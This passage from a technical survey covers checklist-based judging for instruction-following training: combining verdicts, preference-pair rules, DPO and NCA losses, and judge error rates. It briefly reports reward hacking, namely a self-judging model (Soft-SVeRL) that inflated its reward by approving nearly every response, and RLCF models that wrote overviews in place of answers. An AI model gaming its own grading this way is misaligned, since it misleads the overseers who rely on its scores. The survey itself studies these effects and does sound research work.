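| Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | 57.4 | 41.5 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | 66.9 | 56.7 | 65.9 |

The questions were much more useful in all four comparisons when the model writing them had seen eight sample responses. In three of the four, though, the judge still did slightly better with no questions. The questions helped in every comparison only after Shen and colleagues refined them further. They split any question that more than two of the eight responses satisfied, and removed duplicates and questions that favoured a weaker model's responses over a stronger model's. With these steps and a weighting that discounts overlapping questions, GPT-4o reached 73.3% on JudgeBench.

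Some of this advice is meant for picking the better of two responses and doesn't carry over to filtering. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend leaving out basic questions that any current model would pass, since they don't help to rank responses. But a filter that keeps only flawless candidates needs these questions to catch the occasional failure, and it loses little by including them.

Removing questions that favour the weaker model is riskier. Tkachenko and colleagues drop a question if the stronger model's pass rate is more than 0.10 below the weaker model's, based on five responses from the stronger model and three from the weaker one. Suppose the user explicitly sets a 200-word limit. The stronger model tends to write more, and two of its five responses exceed the limit, while all three of the weaker model's stay under it. The pass rates are 0.6 and 1.0, so this rule removes the question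 about length even though it checks something the user asked for.

### RLCF's universal requirement

Sample responses show how models fail before training, but training can produce new failures. In initial experiments with RLCF, models sometimes learned to write a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. For the Shakespeare instruction, that might be "Herein shalt thou find ten Chinese books, both ancient and new, commended in few words", with no titles. Its tone and length are fine, and a lenient judge might even accept the mention of ten books instead of actual titles.

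The remedy in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* was a "universal requirement", a question that the researchers wrote themselves and added to every checklist with the maximum weight of 100. Its two parts are whether the response directly addresses the request without excessive or off-topic information, and whether it suits the context and the instruction, for example by being formal or friendly where appropriate.

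This is a bad question by the paper's own standards, because it tests at least two things and "excessive" is a matter of opinion. However, it checks whether the response does what the user asked, which questions about single constraints and checks run by code both tend to miss.

The paper gives no figures for how common the overviews were or how much the extra question reduced them. The extra question can't rule them out, because RLCF takes a weighted average of the scores. On a checklist of five equally weighted questions, an overview that scored 100 on four and 0 on the universal requirement would still average 80.

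### Model-written and human-written questions

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how far model-written checklists fall short of human-written ones. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses and had human experts write two to ten yes/no questions for each instruction. Unlike in the candidate-based method, the experts could not see the responses, so that their questions would reflect the instruction rather than the quirks of particular answers.

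Models recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' questions, depending on the method. Between 54% and 76% of the models' own questions matched nothing on the experts' lists. Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched questions hallucinations, which seems harsh because a short list can leave out sensible questions. The lower accuracy of judges using model-written questions is stronger evidence of a problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better response 57.8% of the time with its own questions and 84.9% of the time with the experts' questions. The gap was between 22 and 28 percentage points for all seven judges. Having the model write more sets of questions for each instruction did little to narrow it.

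Zhang and colleagues chose pairs in which the worse response looks better on the surface or the instruction is unusually demanding, so the gap is probably smaller on everyday instructions. In one case that shows how the gap arises, a user asked for Java code to convert SQL queries to MongoDB's format, handling "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The experts wrote questions about whether the response admitted this and stated which cases it covered. The model wrote questions that presupposed full coverage and were about particular software libraries the user hadn't mentioned. With the model's questions, the judge accepted a partial converter presented as complete and rejected the honest response.

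A stronger model writes better questions. Dash and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts with known constraints, changing only the source of the checklists. The model scored 73.9% on IFEval before training. After training, it scored 75.1% with checklists it had written itself beforehand, 82.4% with checklists from DeepSeek R1, a much larger model, and 85.9% with the true list of constraints. When they used a larger judge, the gap between the self-written and R1 checklists shrank from about seven points to three, so a good judge can apparently make up for some bad questions, but not all of them.

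### Calibrating a question

A question can have every property in the table above and still mean something different to the judge than to its author. Mehta and colleagues test for this before they use a question. The author grades a reference response by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict. If the verdicts differ, the author looks for an ambiguity and rewrites the question. The author then edits the response so that the correct verdict flips, and checks that the judge's verdict flips too.

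The second half of the test matters because a judge that always answers yes would pass the first half whenever the reference response is good. For the tone question, the author could start with a response in convincing Shakespearean English and confirm that the judge answers yes. The author would then rewrite the recommendations in modern English but keep "Hark!" at the start and "fare thee well" at the end. If the judge still answers yes, the question needs to specify that the whole response must be in Shakespeare's tone.

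In one example, a criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration. The judge failed a poem for the words "his heart", which both begin with "h". The criterion's author had meant alliteration as a poetic device, so the revised criterion defined it as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds. "His" is normally unstressed, so the phrase no longer counts. After the change, the judge agreed with the author on both the original and the edited poem.

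Mehta and colleagues drew other rules from the same process, including one to put the correct answer into any question about facts. The judge can then check the response against that answer instead of relying on memory. This works for "Does the response give 1899 as Lao She's year of birth?" but less well for "Is every recommended book a Chinese book?", because nobody can list every acceptable title.

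The test takes little effort for a single question, but the evidence it gives is fairly weak, because a judge that answered at random would get both verdicts right a quarter of the time. Mehta and colleagues also haven't isolated how much calibration contributes to their training results. The test also takes human labour. Their public benchmark has 1,559 criteria for 75 prompts, and their training set has 1,000 prompts with a median of 19 criteria each. Doing the same by hand for the 130,000 checklists in WildChecklists would be impractical.

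Tkachenko and colleagues automate something similar. A model writes deliberately bad responses whose flaws the current checklist might miss. A separate reviewer sees only the task and one of these responses, and lists the response's defects. Another model call then turns any defects the checklist doesn't cover into new questions. They measured how closely the resulting checklists' rankings of responses matched those from expert-written checklists. This step raised the average correlation from 0.362 to 0.388, the largest gain of any step in the first round of refinement. It finds missing questions, but it doesn't test whether the judge interprets the existing ones as their author intended.

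## Grading candidates and choosing training data

A judge answers each instruction's questions for every candidate response, and the developer uses the answers to choose training data. The resulting data depends heavily on the rule for combining the answers. The same answers may produce a single training example under one rule and seven preference pairs under another.

### UltraIF's grading call

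UltraIF's grading prompt contains the instruction, one response and the evaluation questions. For each question, the judge explains how the response does or doesn't satisfy it, then writes YES or NO. Because a model writes one token at a time, the explanation can affect the verdict only if it comes first. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also has the judge repeat each constraint before explaining its verdict, to keep the judge's attention on what it is checking.

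For the Shakespeare instruction with its 200-word limit, one call returns four explanations and four verdicts. Dash and colleagues instead ask each question in a separate call. This takes more computing because the judge rereads the instruction and response each time, but a mistake on one question can't influence the next answer.

UltraIF outputs records, each with an instruction, its questions, a chosen response and a rejected one. An and colleagues don't state how they pick the two responses when several candidates pass, or when none does.

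### Combining the verdicts

Suppose the judge has graded five candidates for the Shakespeare instruction.

| Candidate | Tone | Ten books | Chinese books | Under 200 words | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4/4 |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3/4 |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3/4 |
| D | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3/4 |
| E | No | No | No | Yes | 1/4 |

The strictest rule requires every answer to be "yes", which keeps only A. This suits fine-tuning, because a model fine-tuned on a flawed response would learn its mistakes. But the rule needs a perfect candidate. Huang and colleagues point out that perfect candidates become much harder to sample as constraints get harder or more numerous, and that a weak model may never produce one.

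For preference pairs, a developer can rank candidates by their share of "yes" answers. A beats the other four, and B, C and D tie with one another but each beat E, so this ranking orders seven of the ten possible pairs. The rule still works without a perfect candidate, since removing A would leave three usable pairs.

However, the pair of B and E is a problem because B has the higher share but exceeds the word limit, which E respects. Training on this pair could teach the model to exceed the limit. The ties also hide information, because B, C and D each fail in a different way. Huang and colleagues give the extreme case of an instruction with six constraints, where one response meets only the first three and another meets only the last three. Their totals are equal even though they differ on every constraint.

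A third rule accepts a pair only if the better response is at least as good on every constraint and better on at least one. Economists call this Pareto dominance. The rule leaves six pairs, because B and E can no longer be compared. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) use it in *IF-RewardBench* to build a test set for judges. They argue that ranking by share can produce pairs that are inconsistent or ambiguous on individual constraints.

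The Pareto dominance rule discards more pairs as instructions gain constraints. If each response has an independent 75% chance of meeting each constraint, Pareto dominance will identify a better response in about 57% of pairs with four constraints, but only 23% with ten. Comparing the share of "yes" answers will do so in about 68% of pairs with four constraints and 79% with ten. Real verdicts aren't independent, but the rule will still tend to discard the most pairs on complex instructions, which models most need to practise.

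The rule also doesn't guarantee clean pairs. In *IF-RewardBench*, annotators reviewed the pairs that met the rule and kept only 71.2% of them. They removed pairs in which both responses broke a constraint but the supposedly worse one broke it less badly. For example, D beats E under the rule, but if D recommends three books and E recommends nine, E is much closer to the requested ten. They also removed pairs that differed greatly in style or writing quality. The verdicts in this test set came from people or checking scripts, so filtering with a model's verdicts would add the model's errors to these problems.

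### Unequal constraints

These rules treat every constraint as equally important. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), which covers models that answer legal questions from supplied documents, ranks the criteria. When the documents contain the answer, it compares two responses first on whether they attempt an answer, then on whether the documents support that answer, then on whether it is correct, and then on whether it is complete. The first criterion on which the responses differ determines which one is preferred, and ties are dropped. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a preference pair.

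If a developer ranked the Shakespeare constraints in the order Chinese books, number of books, tone and length, this method would order all ten pairs, from A down to E. But the problem with B and E would remain, because E can still do better than B on a lower-ranked constraint. Someone also has to choose the ranking, and a user who needs the text to fit on a poster might put length first.

Other methods keep a total score but limit how much meeting some criteria can make up for failing others. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a response scores zero if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise, its score is a weighted sum over all the criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the response meets all of them. Suppose "ten books" and "Chinese books" formed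 a group worth two points, with tone and length worth one each. B and C would still score three, but D would drop to two because its Chinese books would earn nothing without the right number. Grouping makes it harder for a model to earn points on easy criteria while failing the one that matters.

### Changing the instruction to fit the response

Huang and colleagues avoid the need for a perfect response by editing the instruction. Their method, reverse preference optimization, reverses each constraint that the chosen response failed. B failed the word limit, so "under 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words". B now meets all four constraints and E meets none, so they form a clean pair.

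The method can also use E as the chosen response by reversing the constraints on tone, number and nationality. Huang and colleagues sample five responses at each turn of a conversation. They make two pairs from any two responses whose verdicts differ, so that each response is the chosen one in one pair. They assume that learning to follow a constraint is much the same as learning to follow its opposite. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their method beat ordinary preference training by 4.6 and 2.5 points on two multi-turn benchmarks, which supports the assumption.

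Editing an instruction to reverse the constraint a response failed works only if the constraint has a clear opposite. Reversing "under 200 words" gives a normal request, "at least 200 words", but reversing "recommend ten books" gives the unnatural "recommend any number of books except ten". Judging errors can also do new damage by making training reward responses that violate the edited instruction. If the judge wrongly fails a Shakespearean response for its tone, the edited instruction will ask for a different tone, and training will still reward the Shakespearean response.

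### Questions that depend on each other

Some questions only make sense if the answer to another is "yes". *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, by Wen, Ke and colleagues, presents *ComplexBench*, a test set of 1,150 instructions that records these dependencies. If the judge answers "no" to a question, the answer to every question that depends on it also counts as "no".

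One instruction asks the model to describe a painting in under 100 words. If the painting contains an animal, the model should then describe the animal in Chinese. If not, it should give the painting's year, background and impact, in that order. The painting is the *Mona Lisa*, so the second branch is correct. Of the ten questions, the first three cover the opening description, the fourth asks whether the model recognised that there is no animal, and the other six cover what follows.

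Suppose a response describes the painting well, wrongly says that it contains an animal, and then gives the year, background and impact anyway. If each question is marked separately, the response could get nine out of ten. If the dependencies between questions count, it gets three, because the wrong answer about the animal also cancels the six that follow.

On 500 pairs of responses, scores with dependencies agreed with human comparisons 61.4% of the time, against 57.4% without them, a modest gain of about 20 pairs. Asking the judge for a single score from 1 to 10 gave 51.2% agreement.

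Dependencies would also help with the overviews that RLCF's models sometimes wrote in place of a response. An overview that names no titles can pass "Is every recommended book a Chinese book?" because it contains no book that isn't Chinese. If that question depended on "Does the response recommend any books by title?", the overview would fail both. Dependencies matter when a response can earn partial credit, but they don't change the result of a filter that requires every answer to be "yes", since a single "no" already rejects the response.

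### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works by reducing a number called the loss. For one pair of responses, the loss is

```
loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(c|x) / π_ref(c|x) ) − log( π(r|x) / π_ref(r|x) ) ] )
```

Here x is the instruction, c the chosen response and r the rejected one. The model being trained is π, and π_ref is the frozen copy from before training. The term π(c|x) is the probability the model assigns to the whole chosen response, the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

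The first fraction is the chosen response's current probability divided by its probability before training. Its logarithm starts at zero, and is positive if the response has become more likely and negative if less likely. The second fraction is the same ratio for the rejected response. Subtracting the second logarithm from the first shows how far the model has moved towards the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

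The constant β, which An and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to that movement. With a smaller β, the model must move further from its starting point for the same reduction in loss. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the chosen response is better. The negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is low and close to zero when it is near 1.

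Before training, both fractions equal 1, so the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If the chosen response becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.626. It also falls to 0.626 if the chosen response becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the two fractions, so it can fall even as the chosen response becomes less likely.

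### UltraIF's rounds of training

An and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 examples and then applied DPO in three rounds. In each round, UltraComposer made the instructions harder by adding constraints, and the latest version of the model served as the frozen reference. The table shows the results when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated and graded the responses. Multi-IF extends IFEval to three-turn conversations in several languages, and the LiveBench figures are for its instruction-following tasks.

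| Stage | IFEval, strict | Multi-IF, third turn | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 54.0 | 22.3 | 42.2 |
| Round 1, DPO | 55.5 | 24.4 | 42.2 |
| Round 2, DPO | 55.1 | 26.3 | 47.2 |
| Round 3, DPO | 56.8 | 26.1 | 45.7 |
| Round 3, NCA | 58.2 | 26.6 | 49.5 |

The weakness in the DPO loss appeared in practice in the third round, when the gap between chosen and rejected responses kept growing but both became less likely than under the reference model. An and colleagues attribute the lower scores on Multi-IF and LiveBench to this. The evidence for harm is weak, because the Multi-IF scores fell by less than 0.2 points and the IFEval score rose.

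They reran the round with a different loss, noise contrastive alignment (NCA). If R stands for β times the logarithm of a response's fraction, the two losses are

```
DPO loss = −log σ( R_chosen − R_rejected )

NCA loss = −log σ( R_chosen ) − ½ log σ( −R_chosen ) − ½ log σ( −R_rejected )
```

NCA scores each response separately. The two terms for the chosen response have their lowest sum when R_chosen is about 0.69, so the loss pushes that response's probability above its value under the reference model, regardless of the rejected one. The last term makes the rejected response less likely. NCA scored higher than DPO on all three benchmarks in the table, but this was one comparison in one round, and An and colleagues don't report how NCA would have performed in the first two rounds.

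### Scores from 0 to 100

If the limit is 200 words, a yes/no check fails a response of 201 words just as it fails one of 2,000. RLCF's judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, instead gives each response a score from 0 to 100 for each checklist item. Its prompt describes five points on the scale. A score of 75 means the response is professionally acceptable with room for minor improvement. A response with a single critical error scores 0, however good the rest is.

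*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* averages 25 of these scores for each item and weights the items by importance. The table below shows invented scores for B and C and leaves out the universal requirement.

| Item | Weight | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 80 | 95 | 15 |
| Ten books | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chinese books | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Under 200 words | 60 | 10 | 100 |
| Weighted average | | 82.9 | 80.0 |

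B and C had the same share of "yes" answers, but B wins when the answers are weighted. If the length item had a weight of 80 instead of 60, C would win by 81.1 to 78.9. The order depends on weights that a model estimated, and those estimates could easily be off by 20 points.

RLCF samples two responses per instruction, so each instruction yields at most one pair. It keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on any single item and discards the rest as too similar to teach the model much. It would probably keep B and C because they differ by 90 points on length, even though their averages are only 2.9 points apart. But Huang and colleagues consider this kind of pair noisy, since each response is much better than the other on one constraint.

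An appendix compares this filter with one based on differences in the overall score. When the filters discarded 20% or 40% of the pairs, the choice between them made almost no difference. When they discarded 90%, performance dropped sharply on both benchmarks tested. The paper concludes that the scores probably matter more than how the pairs are selected.

*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) makes a theoretical case for graded scores. If the pass mark is above 0.5, a response can improve from 0 to 0.5 on an item without changing its yes/no verdict, so training on verdicts can't reward that improvement or penalize a drop from 0.5 to 0. A scale with more levels captures more of these changes, although any scale with a limited number of levels will miss some.

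The argument depends on the judge placing responses on the scale reliably. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on training a model to write research reports, describes trying three verdicts: satisfied, partially satisfied and not satisfied. Strong judge models agreed less on "partially satisfied", both with one another and with human experts, so the developers converted the three verdicts into two. RLCF averages many scores to address the same unreliability, which reduces random variation but can't correct a judge that consistently gives a 75 to responses that should score higher or lower.

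Fewer than 25 scores per item may be enough for many constraints. Models trained with 3, 5, 10 or 25 did about equally well on IFEval and InFoBench. On FollowBench, using fewer than 25 gave less consistent gains, with significant losses on content and situation constraints. The paper suggests that the extra scores help mainly with difficult, ambiguous constraints.

### Partial credit in online training

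In online reinforcement learning, the combined verdict is used as the reward. Many of these methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to one instruction and compares each reward with the group's average. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

If only a perfect response earns a reward, A gets 1 and the others get 0. The average is 0.2, so training encourages A and discourages the rest. Without A, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. If the reward is the share of "yes" answers, the average is 0.7. B, C and D each get 0.75, so training slightly encourages all three, even though each breaks a constraint. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) uses the term "reward sparsity" for the problem of all-zero rewards. It uses "reward ambiguity" for a related problem with shares, which is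 that responses that meet entirely different constraints can get the same score.

It addresses this by identifying the words responsible for each verdict. A second model, trained on examples that another model has labelled, estimates how relevant each token is to each constraint. If an instruction forbids mathematical formulas, the penalty falls mainly on the tokens in the formula. This works less well for C, which uses modern English throughout. The method adjusts scores within each response, so a constraint that is equally relevant to every token adds nothing to the token-level signal.

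He, Li and colleagues (2025) compared three reward rules in *AdvancedIF*. Their trained model scored 58.1% when only perfect responses, those meeting every criterion, earned a reward, 53.6% when the reward was the share of criteria met, and 55.7% with a mixture of the two. These results favour the strict rule, with two reservations. First, the AdvancedIF test also counts a response as correct only if it meets every criterion, so the strict reward matched the test. Second, the model, Llama 4 Maverick, already met every criterion on about half of the prompts before training, so it rarely faced the shortage of perfect responses that partial credit is meant to solve.

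### Soft-SVeRL

Dash and colleagues studied partial credit in more detail. In their main experiment, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model for longer, using DeepSeek R1's checklists for about 56,000 prompts with IFEval's types of constraint. A separate judge answered each question once, and the reward was the share of "yes" answers. Code could check all the constraints, so they could compare the judge's rewards with nearly perfect ones.

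| Source of reward | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9 |
| 20-billion-parameter judge | 84.2 |
| 120-billion-parameter judge | 85.0 |
| Code | 88.9 |

The judges therefore delivered about 70% of the gain that code did, without access to the code or the true list of constraints.

Dash and colleagues also analysed when a checklist gives a better reward than one verdict on the whole response. They took the ideal reward to be 1 for a perfect response and 0 for any other. Averaging several verdicts reduces random error. The variance of one yes/no verdict can be as high as 1/4, while the average of K independent verdicts has a variance of at most 1/(4K). But averaging introduces a bias, because incomplete responses can get a reward above 0. Even a perfect judge would give C a reward of 0.75 when the ideal is 0.

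The balance depends on how often the judge is wrong. When the 20-billion-parameter judge gave one verdict on the whole response, it rejected 52% of the correct responses and accepted 34% of the incorrect ones. When it checked one constraint at a time, its false rejection rate was 13% and its false acceptance rate was 28%. Applying these rates to the five candidates and assuming independent errors gives the following average squared distances from the ideal reward, where lower is better.

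| Candidate | One verdict on the whole response | Average of four verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| B, C or D | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| E | 0.34 | 0.23 |

The checklist is much better at recognising the perfect response and somewhat better at giving the poor one a low score, but it scores near misses too high. As a model improves, more of its failures become near misses, so this weakness may matter more later in training. However, the calculation penalises partial credit too heavily. GRPO uses the differences between rewards within a group, so inflated rewards do no harm if every response in the group gets the same extra amount.

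In training, the checklist helped with the weaker judge but not with the stronger one. With the 20-billion-parameter judge, the model scored 84.2% when trained with checklists and 80.8% when trained with a single verdict on the whole response. With the 120-billion-parameter judge, the single verdict led to a slightly higher score, 85.6% compared with 85.0% for checklists.

Soft-SVeRL is a version in which the model being trained is also the judge. This removes the need for a second model, but it means the model can raise its reward either by writing better responses or by answering "yes" more often. Without safeguards, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, which Dash and colleagues attribute to the model approving almost everything.

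As safeguards, the researchers also trained the model as a judge, on labelled examples and its own recent responses, and penalised "yes" verdicts on responses that had failed overall. The model also judged each item several times and combined the verdicts. With eight verdicts per item, the score reached 77.0% after 100 steps. This was only 3.1 points above the starting score, and the method still required labelled examples. Training with a separate judge raised the score by more than 10 points over 500 steps.

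### The cost of grading

Grading can take far more computing than training. RLCF's judge graded the responses on one machine with eight H100s, which are high-end graphics processors.

| Scores per item | Hours of grading |
|---|---|
| 3 | 32 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 72 |
| 25 | 92 |

Training each model on the resulting pairs took only about three hours on the same kind of machine. Grading time rises much more slowly than the number of scores, probably because the judge can process the instruction and response once and then generate several scores. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* suggests five scores as a compromise, which cuts grading time by more than half and keeps much of the benefit.

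A yes/no judge needs to give only one answer per question, and UltraIF reduces the number of calls by putting all the questions about a response into one. Step-DeepResearch found a strong judge too slow and expensive for large-scale training, so it trained its own judge model on that judge's verdicts.

Renting a small commercial model can also be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending about $12 on Gemini 3 Flash to grade responses over 50 training steps. At 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, that is 12,800 responses, or about a tenth of a cent each. The prompts averaged 7.4 criteria each. At the same rate, grading two responses to each of RLCF's 130,000 instructions once would cost about $240, although longer responses or checklists would raise the price.

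## How often the judge is wrong, and what that does to the filtered data

A filter that keeps only flawless responses relies on every verdict the judge gives. Researchers compare those verdicts with human labels to find out how often they are false acceptances or false rejections.

The early comparisons were fairly easy. In LLMBar, a test set from 2023, a judge picks which of two responses follows the instruction better. Wen and colleagues report that by 2026 the best judges chose correctly in almost 90% of its deliberately misleading pairs. But a judge can pick the better response without identifying which constraint the other one broke, so newer test sets evaluate the verdict on each constraint.

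### IF-RewardBench

Wen and colleagues built IF-RewardBench from 842 instructions, with an average of 5.4 constraints each, and 6,011 responses by 16 models. Two people labelled whether each response met each constraint, except where a script could check it. A third person checked all their disagreements and about a third of the remaining labels. The responses met 74.6% of the constraints.

The judges then answered yes or no for each constraint, and Wen and colleagues scored them in two ways. The first score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either precision or recall is low. For violated constraints, precision is the share of the judge's "no" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of real violations that the judge marks "no".

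The second score, Kendall's rank correlation, measures how well the verdicts rank the responses to an instruction. It compares the number of response pairs in the right order with the number in the wrong order. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. If there were no ties, a score of 0.6 would mean that 80% of the pairs were in the right order.

| Judge | F1, met constraints | F1, violated constraints | Rank correlation |
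|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.751 | 0.297 | 0.089 |

The people in the first row did not help write the labels, and they scored 0.744 on violated constraints. So some of the labels are debatable, and a judge can't be expected to reach 1.

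The scores on met constraints make the judges look much better than they are. Since the responses meet about three quarters of the constraints, a judge that always answered "yes" would score roughly 0.85 on met constraints and 0 on violated ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B score about the same on met constraints, and they catch few violations without also flagging constraints that were met. UltraIF and RLCF used similar models as judges to choose their training data.

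Judges ranked responses less accurately when the instruction had more constraints or the conversation had at least four turns. They also did worse on responses from stronger models, probably because those responses are better and more alike. The judge may therefore become less reliable as the model being trained improves.

Wen and colleagues also had judges compare two whole responses at a time, without a checklist. All twelve general-purpose models they tested both ways ranked responses less accurately this way. DeepSeek-V3.2's correlation fell from 0.395 to 0.288, and Qwen2.5 72B's from 0.181 to 0.048. Dedicated reward models, which can only judge whole responses, scored 0.133 at best.

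Part of the gap comes from conflicting instructions. In one example, the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) asks for three bullet points marked with asterisks, while the user asks for five marked with dashes. The system prompt takes priority, but judges tended to prefer the response that obeyed the user. On instructions from a source with many such conflicts, 14 of 16 judges ranked responses worse than chance. A checklist avoids the problem because its author has already decided which instruction to follow.

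Checklists lost their advantage when judges had to pick the single best response. On 300 new instructions with eight responses each, 8 of 12 judges chose slightly better responses by overall comparison than by yes/no verdicts on each constraint. DeepSeek-V3.2's choices met 83.5% of constraints with overall comparison and 82.0% with constraint verdicts. Ties may explain some of the difference, because yes/no verdicts often give several responses the same top score, and Wen and colleagues then averaged the true quality of the tied responses.

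### Counting and style

In IF-RewardBench, language-model judges did best on numerical and format constraints, even though they have a reputation for counting badly. They did worst on style and on situation, which covers things like playing a role. Still, *VerIF* found that code was much better than a judge at checking length, format and keywords.

*VerIF* compared a judge with code on the same constraints, while Wen and colleagues compared a judge's verdicts on numerical constraints with those on style, so the two findings are compatible. Whether a response meets a word limit has a definite answer, but two careful readers can disagree about whether it sounds like Shakespeare. A judge can therefore be better at word limits than at tone and still be worse at word limits than a two-line program. The numerical constraints also include small counts, such as a request for two different solutions,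 which are much easier to check than a count of 200 words.

The error rate also depends on the choice of judge. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 individual yes/no questions. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on two types of question.

| Judge | Quantity limits | Style and tone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.7 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 78.6 | 79.4 |
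| gpt-oss-120b | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| o3-mini | 88.6 | 79.0 |

GPT-4o scored about ten points lower on quantities than on tone, while o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, scored about ten points higher on quantities. So the reputation for bad counting was accurate for some older judges. Pan and colleagues kept only questions on which judges had disagreed, so these figures aren't typical error rates. Models also produced most of the labels, and people agreed with 85% of a sample of 160.

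Code is still better for checking a plain word limit. But Wen and colleagues point out that many numerical constraints apply to only part of a response, such as a request for ten titles of no more than eight words each, for which a program would first have to find the titles.

### Strict judges and lenient judges

An F1 score doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. To choose a judge for *SEQUOR*, a test set of long conversations, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) measured the two errors separately. They paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and asked two strong models for one answer that satisfied each constraint and one that violated it. Four candidate judges wrongly accepted 0.7% to 1.7% of the violating answers and wrongly rejected 8.9% to 15.1% of the satisfying ones.

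The test makes violations easy to spot, since a model told to break a rule usually breaks it openly, so these judges may be less strict than they look. Some of the rejections may also have been correct, because people checked only a subset of the answers. The constraints also favored the judges, because Canaverde and colleagues had already removed those on which three of the four candidate judges often disagreed.

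Ordinary responses contain more near misses. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) labelled 653 constraints as met, partly met or violated in responses from a small Qwen model. Most of the judges marked partly met constraints as met more often than as partly met. For the Shakespeare instruction, a response that lists nine Chinese books and one Japanese book would be a near miss.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) deliberately built short science answers that were near misses. Each answer included some of the ten claims on a checklist, and often had a different statement on the same subtopic in place of a missing claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 10.4% of the missing claims as present and only 0.1% of the present claims as missing.

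A judge can also be too strict on ordinary material. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) compared a Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge with human labels on 292 attempts to combine two versions of a program. The judge accepted none of the bad attempts but rejected 64 good ones.

| Material | Judge | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written to order (Canaverde and colleagues) | gpt-oss-120b | 0.7% | 11.5% |
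| Answers written to order (Canaverde and colleagues) | GLM-4.7 | 1.3% | 8.9% |
| Science answers with near misses (Zhu) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Java merges (*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 35% |

For comparison, the 20-billion-parameter judge that Dash and colleagues used in training had a false acceptance rate of 28% and a false rejection rate of 13% on single constraints. Reported error rates vary so widely that a developer can't safely rely on someone else's test of a judge.

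### Verdicts that change

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same response. Lee and colleagues tested this in three ways. They ran the same prompt five times with random sampling. They then turned off the randomness and rearranged the prompt, for example by reordering the constraints. Finally, they changed the response in ways that shouldn't affect any verdict, such as replacing "Sunlight glows on a still pond" with "Sunlight shimmers on a tranquil pond". The table shows how often the verdict on a constraint changed.

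| Judge | Same prompt, five runs | Rearranged prompt | Reworded or reordered response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 2.9% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 14.1% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 5.2% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 6.6% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 14.7% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.4% | 10.5% | 4.5% |

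The first column counts a constraint if any of the five runs differed, while the other columns compare two verdicts at a time, so the first column can't be compared directly with the others. Its figures would be about half as large if measured in pairs.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning was the most consistent judge across repeated runs, but it was less accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a score that gives the three labels equal weight. Rearranging the prompt corrected wrong verdicts about as often as it made right ones wrong.

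That score is needed because plain accuracy is barely informative here. The responses fully met 85.0% of the constraints, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be 85.0% accurate. The most accurate judge in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 85.8%.

### From error rates to bad training data

A short calculation shows how a judge's errors affect the filtered data. Suppose a response meets each constraint with probability p. The judge accepts a met constraint with probability t (one minus the false rejection rate) and a violated one with probability f (the false acceptance rate). The judge then correctly says "yes" to a constraint with probability pt and wrongly says "yes" with probability (1 − p)f.

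The filter keeps a response only if all n verdicts are "yes". If the constraints and the judge's errors are independent, the probabilities multiply:

```
share of responses accepted = [ pt + (1 − p)f ]^n

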